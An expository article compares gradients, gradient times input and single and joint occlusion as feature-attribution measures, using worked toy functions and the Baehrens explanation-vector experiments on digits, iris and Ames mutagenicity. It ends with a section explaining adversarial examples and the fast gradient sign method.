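# Gradients and occlusion as measures of feature importance: joint change versus removal one at a time

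## What a gradient measures and what occlusion measures

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to one prediction. The features are usually pixels for a neural network that classifies photographs, and table columns such as income, age and number of missed payments for a credit model. Researchers also apply the same methods to a network's internal units. People use the scores to check whether a model relies on the features it should, to look for bugs and to decide which inputs to keep.

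Much of the work on feature importance builds on two simple methods. The *gradient* measures how fast the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. *Occlusion* involves removing a feature, running the model again and recording how far the prediction falls. Its name comes from its best-known form, which covers part of a picture with a grey square.

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features and 0 no relation between the orders. The definitions of gradients and occlusion only partly support the common explanation that a gradient moves all the features at once and so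 "captures correlated features", while occlusion handles them one by one and so misses their joint effects.

### Four quantities

A model takes the values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $n$ features in one case and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a score for "cat" or a price estimate. To remove a feature, we must choose a baseline $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, the values that stand for absence. Common choices are zero, mid-grey and the average of a column.

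The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the prediction:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \; \dots, \; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}(x) \right)$$

The gradient's $i$-th component is the rate at which the prediction rises when feature $i$ increases by a tiny amount and every other feature stays fixed. The formula uses no baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies each of these rates by the feature's distance from its baseline:

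$$G_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's difference from its baseline estimates how much the prediction would fall if the feature returned to that baseline, assuming the slope stays constant along the way. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the zero-baseline version as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero.

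Single occlusion replaces the forecast with a measurement. Put $b_i$ in place of $x_i$, leave everything else alone and run the model again:

$$O_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } b_i \text{ in place of } x_i)$$

Joint occlusion does the same for a whole set $S$ of features at once:

$$O_S = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } b_i \text{ in place of } x_i \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S)$$

Computing the gradient takes far less computation than occlusion. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every feature, while single occlusion needs a separate forward pass for each feature. Joint occlusion needs one for each set of features, and a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs alone. Researchers therefore often use the gradient to approximate occlusion, so it matters how accurate the approximation is.

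Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an identity that settles much of this. They state it for a zero baseline; for a general one it reads

$$O_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x \text{ with } b_i + \alpha (x_i - b_i) \text{ in place of } x_i\big)\, d\alpha$$

Single occlusion equals the feature's distance from its baseline times the average partial derivative of the prediction with respect to that feature, as that feature alone changes from the baseline to its present value. Gradient times input multiplies the same distance by the derivative at the present value. The two scores can therefore differ only if the derivative changes between those two values, which means the prediction is nonlinear in that feature. Both formulas hold all other features fixed, so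 changes in those features cannot explain the difference between the scores.

The difference is sometimes small in practice. Ancona and colleagues tested a small, fully connected tanh network that classified handwritten digits, and found that gradient times input came closer to single occlusion than the other gradient-based methods they tried. They took this as a sign that each feature's derivative at the input was close to its average along the path to that input.

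### Three meanings of "together"

Features can change at the same time, they can interact inside the model, and they can be correlated in the data. People use "joint" or "together" for all three, but the claim about gradients is true only of simultaneous change.

Take simultaneous change. Choose a direction $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$, which says how much of each feature to add, and take a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along it. Then

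$$f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i} v_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

When $v$ is the gradient itself, the prediction rises faster than along any other vector of the same length. The gradient therefore describes a move in which thousands of pixels may change at once, which single occlusion does not. But the right-hand side is a sum of one-at-a-time rates, so for a small enough step, the effect of moving all the features together is the sum of the effects of moving each one alone. The gradient can cover every direction with one number per feature only because interactions between features are negligible at this scale.

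Two features interact in a model when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines interaction as "the contextual dependence between features that jointly impact predictions". In a smooth function, two features interact where the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, is nonzero. For example, the derivative of the product $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so doubling $x_2$ doubles the rate at which the product changes with $x_1$. The gradient at a point reflects the other features' values there, but it doesn't show how the rate would change if those values were different, which is the interaction.

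Correlation is a property of the data, and the formulas for the gradient and for single occlusion with a preset baseline do not involve the data. Suppose the second feature equals the first in every recorded case. Then the functions $x_1 x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ agree on all of the data, and training could end at any of them. Their gradients at $(1,1)$ are $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The data determine only the sum of the two components, which is the rate of change when both features move together, and not how that sum divides between the features. Correlation with a neighbouring pixel therefore does not by itself give a pixel a nonzero gradient. Training may happen to spread a model's reliance over several correlated features, and the gradient will then show that spread.

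Occlusion has a different problem with such data. If two features always match, removing one produces the input $(0,1)$, which never occurs, so the model's output there may mean little. Sarpong and Commey use the product function to make this point. Adding the condition that the two features always match doesn't change the model, but it does change what it means for a feature to be absent.

Other measures also mix up interaction with correlation. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that predictive power, meaning how much a group of features reduces a model's squared error, combines the contributions of interactions and statistical dependencies, and it derives a unique way to separate them. For linear models, one way to account for correlation is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. The case of brain recordings depends on this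 formula.

### Three functions of two features

Three very small models illustrate the differences. Each has two features, both with value 1 and baseline 0. The last column gives the sum of the two single-feature occlusions minus the joint occlusion.

| Function | Gradient at (1,1) | Single occlusions | Joint occlusion | Singles minus joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
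| Product: $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant pair: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 | −1 |

The sum and the product have the same gradient and the same single occlusions. Each feature in the sum contributes its own unit regardless of the other, but neither feature in the product contributes anything without the other. This dependence is called *complementarity*, and it means that removing either feature removes the whole joint effect. Only joint occlusion distinguishes the product from the sum.

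This limits a claim made in reviews. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that direct perturbation, its name for occlusion and related methods, fails to capture synergistic interactions between features. The product is about as synergistic as a function can be, and single occlusion registers its full effect twice, once for each feature. But neither single occlusion nor the gradient can show that the features share the effect.

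The redundant pair is the more worrying row. Either feature alone is enough for the full prediction. The two add up to 2 and the function is capped at 1, so reducing one feature slightly, or removing it entirely, does not change the prediction. Removing both eliminates the entire prediction. An analyst who had only the gradient and the single occlusions would conclude that the model ignores both inputs. Switching from occlusion to the gradient does not help, although the common account suggests that it should.

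The last column works as a measure of interaction. Written out for two features, it is

$$O_1 + O_2 - O_{\{1,2\}} = f(x_1, x_2) - f(b_1, x_2) - f(x_1, b_2) + f(b_1, b_2)$$

The interaction term is zero when the features' effects add, positive when the features are complementary, and negative when they are redundant. For two features, it equals the Harsanyi dividend from cooperative game theory.

No method that gives each feature a single score can capture the effect of removing every combination of features for every model. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method has if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the joint occlusion of the set. Single occlusion has the property for $n = 1$ by construction. They prove that the methods they study, including single occlusion and gradient times input, all have it for every $n$ if and only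 if the model behaves linearly. Single occlusion on its own needs only a weaker condition, that the effects of the features add, even if the individual effects are curved.

They also measured how much this matters. For each set size, from one feature to about 80 per cent of them, they drew a hundred random sets and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the effect of occluding the whole set at once. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset. For single occlusion, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, though in simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. The exception, which fits the theorem, was a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods agreed on it, and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size, because the network treated each word much the same regardless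 of the words around it.

### Where the interactions enter

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its successive derivatives there, shows exactly which part of a joint change each measure takes in. Let $d_i = x_i - b_i$ be the distance of feature $i$ from its baseline, and write $f_i$ and $f_{ij}$ for first and second derivatives at $x$. Up to second order, joint occlusion of two features comes to

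$$O_{\{1,2\}} \approx d_1 f_1 + d_2 f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_1^2 f_{11} + d_2^2 f_{22}\right) - d_1 d_2 f_{12}$$

For the single occlusion of feature 1, the second feature does not move, so every term with $d_2$ in it drops out:

$$O_1 \approx d_1 f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} d_1^2 f_{11}$$

Gradient times input is the leading term of the expansion, $d_1 f_1$. Occluding a single feature adds the effect of that feature's own curvature. The mixed derivative $f_{12}$ appears only in the formula for changing both features together.

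For the product, the expansion gives the exact joint occlusion, $1 + 1 - 0 - 1 = 1$. For the redundant pair, it gives 0 when the true value is 1, because $(1,1)$ lies on the flat part of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where every derivative is zero. The smooth function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ has the same value as the redundant pair whenever each feature is either 0 or 1. Its gradient at $(1,1)$ and its single occlusions are also zero, but its mixed derivative is −1, and the expansion gives the correct joint occlusion. Second derivatives therefore reveal some redundancies but miss those where the function is flat around the input and has a kink farther away. Finding those requires removing the features together. Many networks have this kind of shape, with flat or straight pieces joined at kinks, because their units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

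*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) rewrites fourteen attribution methods as sums of Taylor terms and lists single occlusion among the methods "without interaction". That matches the formula for $O_1$, which contains no mixed derivative. But it seems to conflict with the table, where occluding one factor of a product removes the entire joint effect, so that the measure consists entirely of interaction.

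What counts as a first-order effect depends on where the expansion starts. Deng and colleagues expand at the input $x$, where the partner feature is present. For the product $x_1x_2$, the first-order coefficient $f_1$ equals $x_2$, which is 1 at that point, so the first-order term already includes the partner's effect. If the expansion starts at the baseline instead, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both zero, the mixed term supplies the whole output, and removing either factor reduces that output to zero.

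Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, do expand at the baseline, and single occlusion, with its definition unchanged, now comes out as a method that gives every participant the full interaction effect. Their example is a model that recognises a study room from the objects in it:

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

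where each variable is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. With all three present the output is 5. Occluding the book costs 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, which adds up to 9, because the shared effect of 2 enters three times. Deng and colleagues hold that a faithful method should hand out each interaction effect exactly once among the features involved, and single occlusion fails that test by overcounting. (Shapley values pass it, by splitting the 2 into equal thirds; they return with the near-duplicate table columns.) Whether the overcounting is a fault depends on what the score is for. Someone who asks "what would I lose without the desk?" should get the answer 2.

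The starting point of the expansion also matters for gradient times input, and two papers describe it imprecisely. In the study room, gradient times input gives 5, 2 and 2, the same as single occlusion, because the function is linear in each variable taken alone. The 2023 paper nevertheless lists it as passing on only the *independent* effect of each feature. That is right only for an expansion at the input, because the desk has no independent effect in an expansion at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey make a similar mistake when they describe gradient times input as the first-order term of an expansion "around the origin". The derivative is taken at the input $x$, and the linear approximation is then extended to the origin. For the product, a first-order expansion around the origin would give both features a score of zero.

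Gradients and occlusion both reflect interactions, because each measures a feature's effect while the features it interacts with are present. Neither separates the part of that effect due to interactions from the part due to the feature alone.

### Flat stretches, and features with nothing to remove

Two situations are enough to make the gradient and single occlusion part ways, and each needs only one feature.

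The function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply from $x = 0$ and then levels off. At $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0, its gradient is $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$ and its occlusion effect is $1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$. The feature accounts for nearly all of the output, yet the gradient is nearly zero. This is called *saturation*, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of the model's output around the input.

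Saturation can make gradients and occlusion rank features in opposite orders. If we add a second feature with a linear effect, the function becomes $1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.5\,x_2$. When both features are 1, the second has the larger gradient, 0.5 compared with 0.034, but occluding the first changes the output more, by 0.993 compared with 0.5. The features do not interact, they are equally far from the baseline, and the calculation uses no data.

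*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) treats saturation as a defect of gradients as explanations. It proposes Sensitivity(a), which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and its baseline differ only in that feature and the predictions differ. Gradients violate this requirement for $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, because the gradient is zero on the flat part. The paper introduces integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) instead compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. This lets importance pass through a unit even when its gradient is zero, which is useful for units such as the sigmoid and tanh that level off at both ends.

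Single occlusion always meets Sensitivity(a), because removing the only feature that differs from the baseline recovers the whole difference in output. But the requirement applies only when a single feature differs, so single occlusion doesn't violate it by scoring both features zero in the redundant pair, where two differ. If the question is what a small change would do, the saturated gradient of 0.034 is correct.

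In the other situation, a feature is already at its baseline. Occluding it alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives zero however the model uses that feature. For example, if a loan applicant has no missed payments and the baseline is also none, occlusion gives zero for missed payments. The gradient may still be large and negative, which would indicate that a first missed payment would lower the applicant's score.

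Changing the baseline alone can make occlusion disagree with the gradient. For the product function at $(1,1)$, changing the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the single occlusions from 1 and 1 to 0 and 1, because the first feature already equals its new baseline value. The gradient is still $(1,1)$.

Opinions differ on whether it is a flaw to give a feature a score of zero when it equals its baseline. Deng and colleagues (2021) call this a bias because, against a black baseline, white pixels tend to get large scores and black pixels scores near zero, even if the object in the picture is black. The theory behind Shapley-based explanations instead requires the zero score, as an axiom called missingness. The axiom makes sense for a score meant to divide up the difference between this prediction and the baseline prediction, since a feature that equals its baseline can't explain any of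 that difference. But the example of the black object shows that the scores then depend heavily on which baseline is chosen.

Gradient times input does badly in both situations. It gives the saturated feature a score of only 0.034 because the slope there is nearly zero. A feature at its baseline gets a score of zero because its distance from the baseline is also zero.

### Where to put the next dollar

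Saturation and interactions are not needed for a reversal. Ancona and colleagues give an example with a model that is entirely linear. It predicts a person's capital in ten years, $C$, from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$. Someone deciding where to invest more should choose the second option, where each extra dollar returns nearly ten times as much. Suppose the person has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The capital is then 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (The paper gives the second contribution as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 shows that this is a misprint.) Removing either investment lowers the total by exactly its contribution, so single occlusion gives the same values as gradient times input. Both measures rank the first investment well above the second,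 while the plain gradient ranks it well below.

Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of adding one more dollar and occlusion measures the effect of removing all the dollars already invested. The rankings differ only because the first investment is 100,000 dollars from its baseline and the second is 1,000. The plain gradient also depends on the units, which makes it risky to compare across the columns of a table. If the first investment is recorded in thousands of dollars, its gradient becomes 1,050, far above the other, though the investment is the same. Occlusion and gradient times input stay the same when the units change.

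Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a *local* attribution and the scores that refer to a baseline *global* ones. They assign global scores to the task of explaining what the presence of a feature did for the output, and local ones to the task of working out how an input should change to get a different output. This distinction is sound, but their statement that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear is too generous, because the model in their own example is linear and the rankings are opposite. In a linear model, gradient times input agrees with single occlusion, and the plain gradient also gives the same order if all the features lie above their baselines by the same amount.

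## Changing a digit or a molecule: the gradient as a direction for editing

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) builds a general method of explanation on the question of what to change, which is also what an investor asks when deciding where to put the next dollar. The paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010, uses small classifiers, and later methods have overtaken it, but it is the first general statement of the idea that the gradient of a prediction can serve as its explanation.

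Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a classifier assigns to the positive class. Baehrens and colleagues explain the classification of a case $x_0$ by the gradient of $p$ at $x_0$, which they call the *explanation vector*. With more than two classes, they take the gradient of the probability that the case belongs to any class other than the predicted one, so the vector points away from the predicted class.

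### Edges and corners

Their first example has two features, the coordinates of a point in a plane. One class forms a right-angled triangle with two edges parallel to the axes. The model is a Gaussian process classifier, which compares a new point with the training points and returns a smooth probability. A method that ranks features for the whole dataset would correctly find both coordinates equally important. The gradients also show that one coordinate decides almost everything along the two edges parallel to the axes, while both contribute on the hypotenuse and at the corners.

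"Both contribute" here means that both partial derivatives are nonzero, which happens for two different reasons. Near the hypotenuse, the probability depends on roughly one quantity, a weighted sum of the coordinates, and at the edge itself their effects add. If the axes were rotated so that one crossed the hypotenuse at a right angle, a single feature would decide the classification there. Near the right-angled corner, a point belongs to the triangle only if each coordinate is on the correct side of its own limit. The probability there behaves like a product, so the effect of one coordinate depends on the other. The gradient has two sizeable components in both places, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases, just as it didn't distinguish the sum from the product in the table of small functions.

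### A stand-in built from averages

Many classifiers return only a label, which stays constant until it jumps to another, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Baehrens and colleagues therefore approximate such a classifier with a smooth one, called a *Parzen window* classifier. They first label the training cases with the original classifier's predictions. The probability of a class at a new case $z$ is then the weighted share of training cases with that label, where the weights fall off with distance from $z$ along a bell curve of width $\sigma$. They choose $\sigma$ so that the two classifiers agree on as many labels as possible.

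The paper's formula for the stand-in's gradient is long, but it rearranges to

$$\hat{\zeta}(z) = \frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma^2}\,\big(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{own}}\big)$$

where $q$ is the share of votes for the case's own class, $m_{\text{own}}$ is the average of the training cases in that class, weighted towards those near $z$, and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the same average for the other class. The explanation is the difference between two local averages, multiplied by a number.

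This matters for the claim that gradients capture correlated features. The gradient of a fixed model doesn't involve the data, but these averages do. Suppose two pixels match in every training image and the classifier uses only the first. The two pixels then have the same average within each class, so the stand-in gives them the same score. Its gradient reflects the correlation only because the stand-in came from the data, and it no longer shows which pixel the classifier uses. Baehrens and colleagues accept a form of this limitation when they note that two classifiers that agree on all labels receive exactly the same explanation. They also note that the classifier can label any number of extra cases. Adding cases in which the two pixels differ would separate their scores.

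A small example uses the iris dataset, which describes 150 flowers of three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals (the leaves that enclose the bud). The classifier had to tell *Iris versicolor* from the other two species by a vote among each flower's four nearest training flowers, and it got 4 of 50 test flowers wrong. The explanation vectors for the other two species both pointed towards *versicolor*, but from opposite sides, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single score per feature for the whole dataset could not show this difference in direction.

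Baehrens and colleagues conclude that the most important feature is the combination of petal length and petal width, whose product roughly gives the petal's area. The vectors support considering length and width together, since they point toward changing both at once, which is also how two groups of real flowers would differ. But they aren't evidence that the product matters, because a classifier that used a weighted sum of length and width could produce the same vectors.

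### Strokes that are missing

The next experiment classified 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits from the USPS set as "two" or "eight". The classifier was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. It was trained on 47 twos and 53 eights, and it classified all of these correctly but misclassified 5 of 100 test digits. The stand-in's labels differed from the classifier's on 2 of the 100 test digits.

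For some twos, the explanation vector showed the strokes that would complete an eight. For others, it also showed ink to remove. One "two" was actually a dash included in the data by mistake, and its vector showed what to add and what to erase. Baehrens and colleagues checked the vectors by moving each image along its original vector in equal steps, without recalculating the vector, and displaying the resulting digits. Several twos turned into eights. The eights were harder to change, and some never became twos. Baehrens and colleagues suggest this was probably because they lay deep inside the cloud of eights. The vectors were fainter on test digits.

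Single occlusion with a blank baseline can't show which strokes to add to turn one digit into another. A pixel without ink is already at its baseline, so occlusion and gradient times input both give it a score of zero, while the plain gradient can give it a nonzero score.

This obstacle comes from the choice of baseline, however, and a different one could be used. If "removing" a pixel means filling it with ink, the empty pixels get scores and the inked ones get none. A single dot is too small to make a stroke, so a useful test would fill in a group of pixels together. Erasing works just as well when the relevant ink is already there. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) gives the example of turning a nine into a four, which a person would do by erasing the top. Blanking those pixels together is a joint occlusion that also makes the edit.

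Later experiments suggest that much of the digit result is due to the stand-in rather than the gradient. By the formula above, the vector for a "two" is the average nearby eight minus the average nearby two, so it is bound to look like pieces of handwriting. *CounteRGAN* (2020) reports that adjusting pixels by gradient descent got a neural network to label other digits "4", but through subtle, highly unrealistic changes. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019), optimising the pixels directly likewise leads to an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier (see the next section).

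The usual remedy is to search only among images that a generative model can produce, so that every candidate looks like a digit. The edit then depends on a second model, and *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* cautions that poor generative models give poor edits. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) edits digits this way and also turns the edits into feature importance scores.

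### What a chemist can change

The third experiment took gradients directly from the classifier rather than from a stand-in. Drug developers need to avoid compounds that cause mutations in DNA, and the Ames test screens for them by looking for mutations in bacteria. Baehrens and colleagues had Ames results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by how many times it contained each of 142 molecular substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed its gradients for the other 4,512. The area under the curve was 84 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen mutagenic compound had an 84 per cent chance of scoring above a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one.

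They then averaged the gradients over the test compounds and ranked the 142 substructures. Chemists knew ten of these as *toxicophores*, groups that tend to make a molecule mutagenic. Nine ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, and very few compounds in the data contained it. Five substructures known to counteract toxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to 140, the lowest possible mean for five features.

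Agreement this close is good evidence that the model had learned some real chemistry and that the gradients reflect it. But the comparison tests the model and the gradients together, so a mismatch could come from either. The low rank of aromatic nitrosamine, for example, may accurately describe a model that had seen too few examples. Later checks of this kind have the same problem, including *Interpreting neural network models for toxicity prediction by extracting learned chemical features* (2024), which compares explanations of neural networks with the structural alerts of an expert system.

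Averaging the gradients hid a difference between steroids and other compounds. An epoxide, a ring of one oxygen and two carbon atoms, usually makes a molecule more mutagenic, and its gradient was positive in almost all the epoxide-containing compounds that were not steroids. In almost all epoxide-containing steroids, the gradient was just below zero. Toxicologists had described this immunity of steroids in 1983, but nobody had programmed it into the model. Detecting this interaction between the epoxide and the rest of the molecule requires comparing the gradients of many molecules. Removing the epoxide from each molecule might have shown the interaction equally well, but the paper doesn't include that test.

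A chemist can add or remove only whole substructures, such as an epoxide, but the gradient describes the effect of very small changes in their counts. The ranking hides the fact that using the gradient to decide how to modify a compound means extrapolating the slope to a change of one whole substructure.

Adding one group to a molecule can be a very long step. Baehrens and colleagues standardised the counts, so the gradient gives the change in probability per standard deviation of a count. If one compound in a hundred contains a certain group once and the rest don't contain it, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so adding one group moves the count by about ten standard deviations. Measuring the slope per added group can also change the ranking. Suppose this rare group has a gradient of 0.02 per standard deviation and a common group, whose count has a standard deviation of 1, has a gradient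 of 0.05. The common group ranks higher by gradient, but the rare group ranks higher per added group, with a slope of 0.2 compared with 0.05.

The right measure of whether a compound would be safer without its epoxide is removal, which means lowering the epoxide count by one and running the model again. Raising each substructure's count by one instead is the right way to find out which groups to avoid adding. Doing both for all 142 substructures takes at most 284 runs, which is little computation for a model of this size. The gradient is still useful for making a shortlist, especially for groups the molecule lacks, and it would be the natural measure if the features were continuous.

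Real modifications also tend to change several counts at once. A chemist who converts an aromatic nitro group into an aromatic amine removes one of the ten toxicophores and adds another. The estimated change in the model's output is the gradient's amine component minus its nitro component, with both scaled to a change of one group. Recomputing all the counts for the new molecule and running the model on them is more reliable.

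Removing one group at a time can miss groups that matter. Webb, Hanser and colleagues (2014), in *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*, point out that a molecule with several toxicophores may keep its "mutagenic" label when it loses any one of them. This is the same problem as the redundant pair, and the gradient doesn't solve it, because a probability already close to 1 hardly responds to small changes. Webb and colleagues instead run the model on fragments of the molecule, from small pieces up to the whole, so that they can see each toxicophore's effect without the others.

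### One direction among many

Baehrens and colleagues name two main differences between their method and the removal methods of the time. Their method handles continuous features without dividing them into steps. It also allows any weighted combination of features to change, while the removal methods change one feature at a time or omit a set of them.

The second claim is true of the question they pose. They look for the step of a given length that most increases the probability of leaving the current class, and that step may change every feature. For small steps, the best direction is the gradient. But each of its components is still the rate of change for one feature alone, so the gradient leaves out the interactions that a method that omits two features together would measure. The eights that never became twos illustrate that the best direction at the start may not lead to the other class.

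The best direction for an edit also depends on how one measures distance. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) uses the mean and covariance of the data to measure how far an edited digit has moved from the original. When the edits are allowed to move further, they come closer to a typical example of the desired class and do not become adversarial.

### The centre of a cluster

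The paper acknowledges a case in which the gradient gives no explanation. Three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. Only the horizontal coordinate affects the class. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so every partial derivative there is zero, including the one for the horizontal coordinate.

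Their remedy is to use the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. Near the centre, suppose the probability of belonging to another class is $1 - e^{-x_1^2/2}$. Its gradient at the origin is $(0, 0)$, and its Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probability curves upwards most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, here $(1, 0)$, the horizontal axis. The eigenvector has no preferred sign, which is appropriate here because moving either left or right leads out of the class.

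Occlusion may do no better at this point. If the clusters are evenly spaced and equally large, the average of the data lies at the centre of the middle cluster, so replacing either coordinate with its average changes nothing. With a baseline inside the left or right cluster, occlusion would show that the horizontal coordinate matters.

The Hessian also fails where the probability is completely flat, as in the *saturation* of the previous section. For classifiers that need a stand-in, Baehrens and colleagues suggest widening the Parzen window so that distant cases of the other class have more influence. In one of their tests, the window that made the stand-in match a support vector machine most closely gave zero vectors inside the classes, and a wider one gave vectors that pointed to the other class. When they widened it further, only two directions remained in the whole plane, and some of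 the vectors pointed the wrong way. This happens because, in the stand-in's formula, a very wide window gives every case almost the same two averages.

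## Image changes in which no single pixel matters

Adjusting an image of a digit along a neural network's gradient can make the network label it as a different digit, even though a person still reads the original one. In such an *adversarial example*, the adjustment usually covers the whole image, and each pixel changes too little for a viewer to notice. Hiding pixels one at a time would seem to miss this effect entirely.

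### Many tiny steps that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a purely linear model has the same weakness. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of $n$ pixel values, so that the gradient is simply $w$. Move every value by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

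$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No pixel moves further than $\varepsilon$, but the total grows with the number of pixels.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. In an invented example, the average weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, which in Goodfellow and colleagues' test on photographs matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Moving one value by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by about 0.00007, while moving all of them shifts it by about 10.5.

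The shift is large mostly because the signs of the changes are coordinated. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down, the expected shift would be zero. With weights of equal size, a typical shift would be $0.00007 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.027$, nearly 400 times smaller than the coordinated one.

Hiding a single value that lies a distance of 1 from its baseline changes the score by about 0.01. This is far more than the change from the tiny step, but only about a thousandth of the change from the coordinated shift. Hiding the values one by one would therefore reveal none that mattered much.

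However, that person would already have nearly everything the attack needs. In a linear model, single occlusion equals $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so dividing by $x_i - b_i$ gives the weight of every value that isn't already at its baseline. An occlusion score alone doesn't show which way to push a pixel, because a positive score can come from a bright pixel with a positive weight or a dark one with a negative weight. The gradient gives the direction for each pixel, and the attack changes them all at once without relying on any interaction between them.

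The total grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight doesn't shrink as pixels are added, so high dimension is not enough by itself. The true class of the image must also stay the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, represents the true classes with a second linear classifier and shows that adversarial examples exist when the image lies further from the true boundary than from the learned one. Reaching the learned boundary requires changing each value by $|w \cdot x| / \sum_i |w_i|$. In the invented example, an image with a score of 5 needs a change of only 0.0033 per value.

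For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign of the gradient of the training loss, and called this the *fast gradient sign method*. They tested it on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This raised the error of a linear classifier of threes and sevens from 1.6 to 99 per cent, though the pattern of signs did not look related to either digit. A small neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

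The linear argument describes such networks only roughly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function is more nonlinear on the way to the adversarial version than in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the slope stays constant, though a function can have many kinks and still rise overall. The dimension argument also has a version that doesn't need linearity. For one simple synthetic dataset, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound that links any classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point.

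### Real patterns or quirks of one network

The coordinated change might contain information about the new class, or it might exploit an accident of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it contains real information. They use "feature" to mean a function of the whole image, such as how furry it looks, which is less confusing to call a "pattern". They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has altered each image within a set limit. They claim that standard networks learn many patterns that are useful but not robust.

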